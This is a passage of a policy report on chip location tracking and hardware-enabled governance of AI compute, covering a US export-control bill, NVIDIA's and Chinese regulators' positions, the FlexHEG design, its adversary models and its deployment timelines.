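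The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

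NVIDIA's announcement of 30 November makes Foster's account more believable, since the company now requires customers to verify location. But the association has a point about testing. A GPU that answers a landmark server is fairly easy to build, but NVIDIA's statements don't show that a determined owner couldn't fake the answer. Smaller chip makers may also lack NVIDIA's attestation hardware and worldwide servers, though they could still use the physical audits the bill allows.

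Chinese regulators, by contrast, worry that tracking will work and that the United States will use it for more than tracking. When the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20 in July 2025, it cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and claims that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. A Chinese buyer cannot easily check NVIDIA's denial, because the firmware is closed. Beijing's objections also go beyond surveillance. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported Beijing's response when the three export-control measures moved towards the defence bill that July.

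A location check that only measures the delay of a signed reply is far less intrusive than a remote shutdown, but the same signed firmware updates could deliver either one. A buyer worried about a future shutdown command could reasonably object to the update process even if today's firmware were harmless.

### Proposals and the attackers they assume

Research proposals for governing chips differ greatly in how hard they assume an owner will try to cheat. The most ambitious assume the owner has the resources of a government.

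Petrie and Aarne set out the FlexHEG design in detail. A secure processor, called the *guarantee processor*, would monitor the AI chip and check its activity against agreed rules. A *secure enclosure* would protect the processor and the chip from tampering. The design would be open source, and changing a rule would require approval from enough of the parties named in advance. An AI company could then prove, for example, that it had kept to a limit on training without showing anyone its model.

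An owner who cheats may be a *covert* or an *overt* adversary. A covert adversary wants to avoid getting caught, so it is enough for the enclosure to show signs of tampering. An overt adversary doesn't mind getting caught. For example, a government might sign a treaty, build up its stock of chips and then openly break the seals. To deter that, the enclosure would have to disable the chip permanently before anyone could bypass the rules or extract the keys.

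| Proposal | Strongest owner it can handle | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software on the server | One that cooperates | Switching it off or altering it |
| Signed replies with timing | One that can relay messages but not copy a key | A copied key near the landmark |
| Firmware that needs a licence | One that can change software but not attack the chip physically | A glitch that lets unlicensed firmware start |
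| FlexHEG with a tamper-evident enclosure | A covert adversary with physical access | Opening it without leaving signs, or never allowing an inspection |
| FlexHEG with a self-disabling enclosure | An overt adversary with physical access | Getting past the enclosure before it reacts |

Stronger protection takes longer to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the new parts to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. They wanted deployment by 2027, but if manufacturers started in January 2027, the whole process would take 3.7 to 7.9 years and finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

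One proposal to save time is to add a guarantee processor to existing servers, perhaps by replacing the network card or the BMC. A new network card could see and control the data passing between servers, which would help to count computation and limit clusters. However, a retrofitted part is easier to separate from the GPU, so it would need an enclosure around both. Confidential computing also currently blocks other devices from reading a GPU's memory directly, so NVIDIA would have to change this protection for a guarantee processor that relied on such access.

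The cost also has to be low enough for AI companies to accept. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be acceptable in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations require it and 20 per cent with strong political support.

Design studies and bills don't test attestation in the field. Fleet Intelligence is in real use, but its deployment on 100,000 GPUs provides evidence only about cooperative customers. A more informative trial would give a skilled team several hundred enrolled GPUs for months and pay the team to try to move some of them to another country without the regulator noticing.
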